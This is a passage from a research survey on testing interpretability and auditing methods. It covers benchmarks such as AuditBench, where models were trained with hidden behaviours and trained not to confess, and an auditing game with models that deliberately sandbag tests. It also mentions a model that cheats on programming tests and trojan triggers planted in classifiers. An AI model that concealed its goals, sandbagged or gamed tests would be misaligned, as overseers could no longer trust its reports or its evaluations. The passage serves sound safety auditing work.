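One way around the problem is to build the network by hand or with a compiler, so that its maker knows what every part does. Transformers compiled by Tracr are the standard example. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends requiring methods to recover known mechanisms like these before anyone uses them on opaque models. It also points to InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. Tests on such networks can expose a faulty method, but a method may pass them by relying on the networks' unusually tidy weights.

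*MIB* (2025) tests methods on ordinary language models, whose circuits nobody built by hand. It compares methods on four tasks and five models, with one track for locating circuits and another for finding meaningful variables in a model's activations. Researchers had already studied two of the tasks, indirect object identification and arithmetic, in detail. The benchmark includes the other two because nobody had studied them that way. On the second track, sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain dimensions of the activations, while methods trained with labelled examples did better than both. Because the models' circuits aren't known in advance, a high score means that a method did well on the benchmark's metrics, not that it found a circuit known to be there.

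When the true circuit isn't known, a published one can serve as a substitute. Khadka applied his trained search program to six tasks that were not in its training set and whose important components earlier researchers had named. Its circuits contained 42 of the 44 named components. This is encouraging, but the circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections in a graph of only 158 nodes, so they could easily include a named component even if the program had not identified its role. The comparison also can't reveal anything the earlier researchers missed.

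### Searching for a planted behaviour

A test closer to safety work is to plant an unwanted behaviour in a model and ask people or AI agents to find it. Casper describes an early version in which his group planted 12 trojans (hidden triggers) in an image classifier. People looked at pictures produced by an interpretability method and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

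Later exercises used language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2025 in which three of four human teams found a planted objective. People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri's team built a test for AI agents. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests or a habit of praising only researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

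With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had another language model write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text. The effect of tools that did use internals depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success with internal tools, on average |
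|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Imitating safe answers | +6.7 points |
| From example conversations | Imitating safe answers | Less than 1 point |
| From documents describing it | Also penalised for confessing | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Also penalised for confessing | −3.8 points |

Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. By chatting with one model, the agent discovered that it was sceptical of AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance led it to ask the right questions. But with two of the tools that don't use internals, it succeeded in 15.

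Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent may fail to use good evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking generic coding questions. The scores therefore depend on the agent as well as the tool, and Haiku 4.5 is a weak investigator by late-2026 standards. Still, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports that auditing agents get no clear gains from current internal tools such as activation oracles, which describe a model's activations in words.

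Every AuditBench model has something to find, and wrong guesses aren't penalized, so the test can't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game that did measure them. A red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests (sandbagging). The rest were honest but could have distracting quirks. To win, a blue team had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for every sandbagger and at most 50% for every honest model, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

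After up to 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. In a second phase of up to 80 hours, it could also train the models, and it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called all five honest. Classifiers that used the models' activations flagged one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms, and the team couldn't tell which results to trust. One blue team and five models in the main game are too few to give reliable detection rates, but the results do show how misleading a test without honest models could be, since the blue team's suspicions would have looked much more accurate.

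### What internal access adds

A tool that examines a model's internals may seem to help only because nobody asked the model the right question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by fixing in advance what 720 small models say about themselves. Each model answers yes or no from ten pieces of information, using a planted rule that depends on one to four of them. For example, whether a model violates a safety policy might depend only on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some to give a false one and some to give no explanation.

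An agent saw ten examples of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted the model's answers to other questions. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
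| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how strongly each piece of information affects the answer. It gave the best predictions when the model's explanation was missing or false, which is when an auditor needs help. According to Zhong and colleagues, the tools that didn't help mainly detected which information the model was reading, such as a car's colour, rather than whether it mattered to the decision. An AI research agent made 78 attempts to improve the best method over about 25 hours, and improved it by only one or two points.

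Even the best method had little success with complicated rules. When a rule used four pieces of information, relevance patching led to 60.8% correct predictions. Always giving the more common answer would score between 50% and 60%.

### Whether planted mechanisms are easier to find

Blind tests that use planted behaviours may be too easy, because brief training on one behaviour could leave clearer traces than ordinary training, where behaviours develop gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, citing evidence that such brief training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that a tool's gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

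Zhong and colleagues reply that failures are still informative. If a tool can't find a simple planted rule under favourable conditions, it is unlikely to manage the harder real task. This is a good reason to reject methods that fail on planted mechanisms, but it gives no support to methods that pass.

The reply also wrongly assumes that planted mechanisms are easier in every respect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 80 of the Pando models and found that training had damaged them. Their scores for general conversation had dropped to about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Planting the same rules again with a gentler training method largely repaired the damage. The logit lens, a tool that reads intermediate activations as if they were the final output, tended to improve more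 at revealing the rule in models whose general abilities recovered more. It also worked better on the less damaged models in a second collection of 19.

So some of the failures on planted rules may come from the damage. The evidence is a correlation for one tool and doesn't overturn the Pando results. But a researcher who plants a behaviour should also check that the model still talks and reasons normally. Wang and colleagues suggest moving the trained weights partway back towards the original ones, which undoes some of the damage but weakens the behaviour somewhat.

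Deliberately planting a behaviour can also make it harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained models specifically to fool evaluators, which may have made them harder to catch than models that start sandbagging by accident. In AuditBench, the average success rate for the same 14 behaviours was 51.3% with the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% with the hardest. Nobody knows which combination most resembles a natural case, so a single success rate is weak evidence of how often a method would find one.

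### A checklist for circuit claims

Most explanations will never go through a blind test, so other researchers have to review the evidence. In June 2026 Lan and colleagues proposed a public website for this. Researchers would attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to particular claims, and use them to develop shared guidelines. The plan needs volunteers it doesn't yet have. Some researchers may think it's too early to set standards, and Lan's team answers that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision.

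As a demonstration, they wrote a checklist of ten items for anyone who claims to have found a minimal circuit. The items include evidence that the circuit is sufficient and necessary, tests on held-out data, and comparisons with random baselines. A language model reads the explanation and marks each item as present or missing. On a toy explanation of the indirect object circuit, it ticked eight items and flagged two:

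- The explanation didn't report whether the result was stable across random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in an experiment.
- It didn't explore ties in pruning. If two connections look equally unimportant, the one that the program happens to remove first can decide which circuit is left.

Both omissions matter because either could hide a second circuit that works just as well. But the language model only reads the text and doesn't rerun anything, so a false statement that the result held for ten seeds would pass its check.

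Lan and colleagues also describe an imaginary audit that goes further. A study claims to have found the parts of a medical model that recognise signs of a heart attack. The auditors reproduce its main results, then notice that it measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose that patching a part raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and that of "non-urgent" from 0.4 to 0.6, at the expense of other words. The study would count the part as important, although "non-urgent" is still twice as likely. The logit difference would show that the part has no effect on the choice between the two words. Auditors could miss this mistake if their checklist covered only whether the researchers did a patching experiment.

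### Whether independent teams agree

Nobody appears to have counted how often separate teams find the same circuit in the same network, and the known cases are mixed. Lan and colleagues discuss one case, which involves small networks trained on group multiplication, a generalisation of modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published conflicting explanations of these networks, and both papers passed peer review. Wu and colleagues (2025) then showed that each explanation was partly right, but that the two could not be compared because the teams had used different methods. Peer reviewers who saw only one of the papers would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

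Repeating an analysis with a different test can also change the conclusion. Lan's team mentions a researcher who re-examined the indirect object circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. The result appeared in a comment under a blog post, where someone relying on the paper could easily miss it.

Contest organisers could measure agreement directly by giving several teams the same network and not letting them share their work until all had submitted a circuit. If the network came from a compiler, the organisers would know its mechanism and could also check whether the teams that agreed were right.
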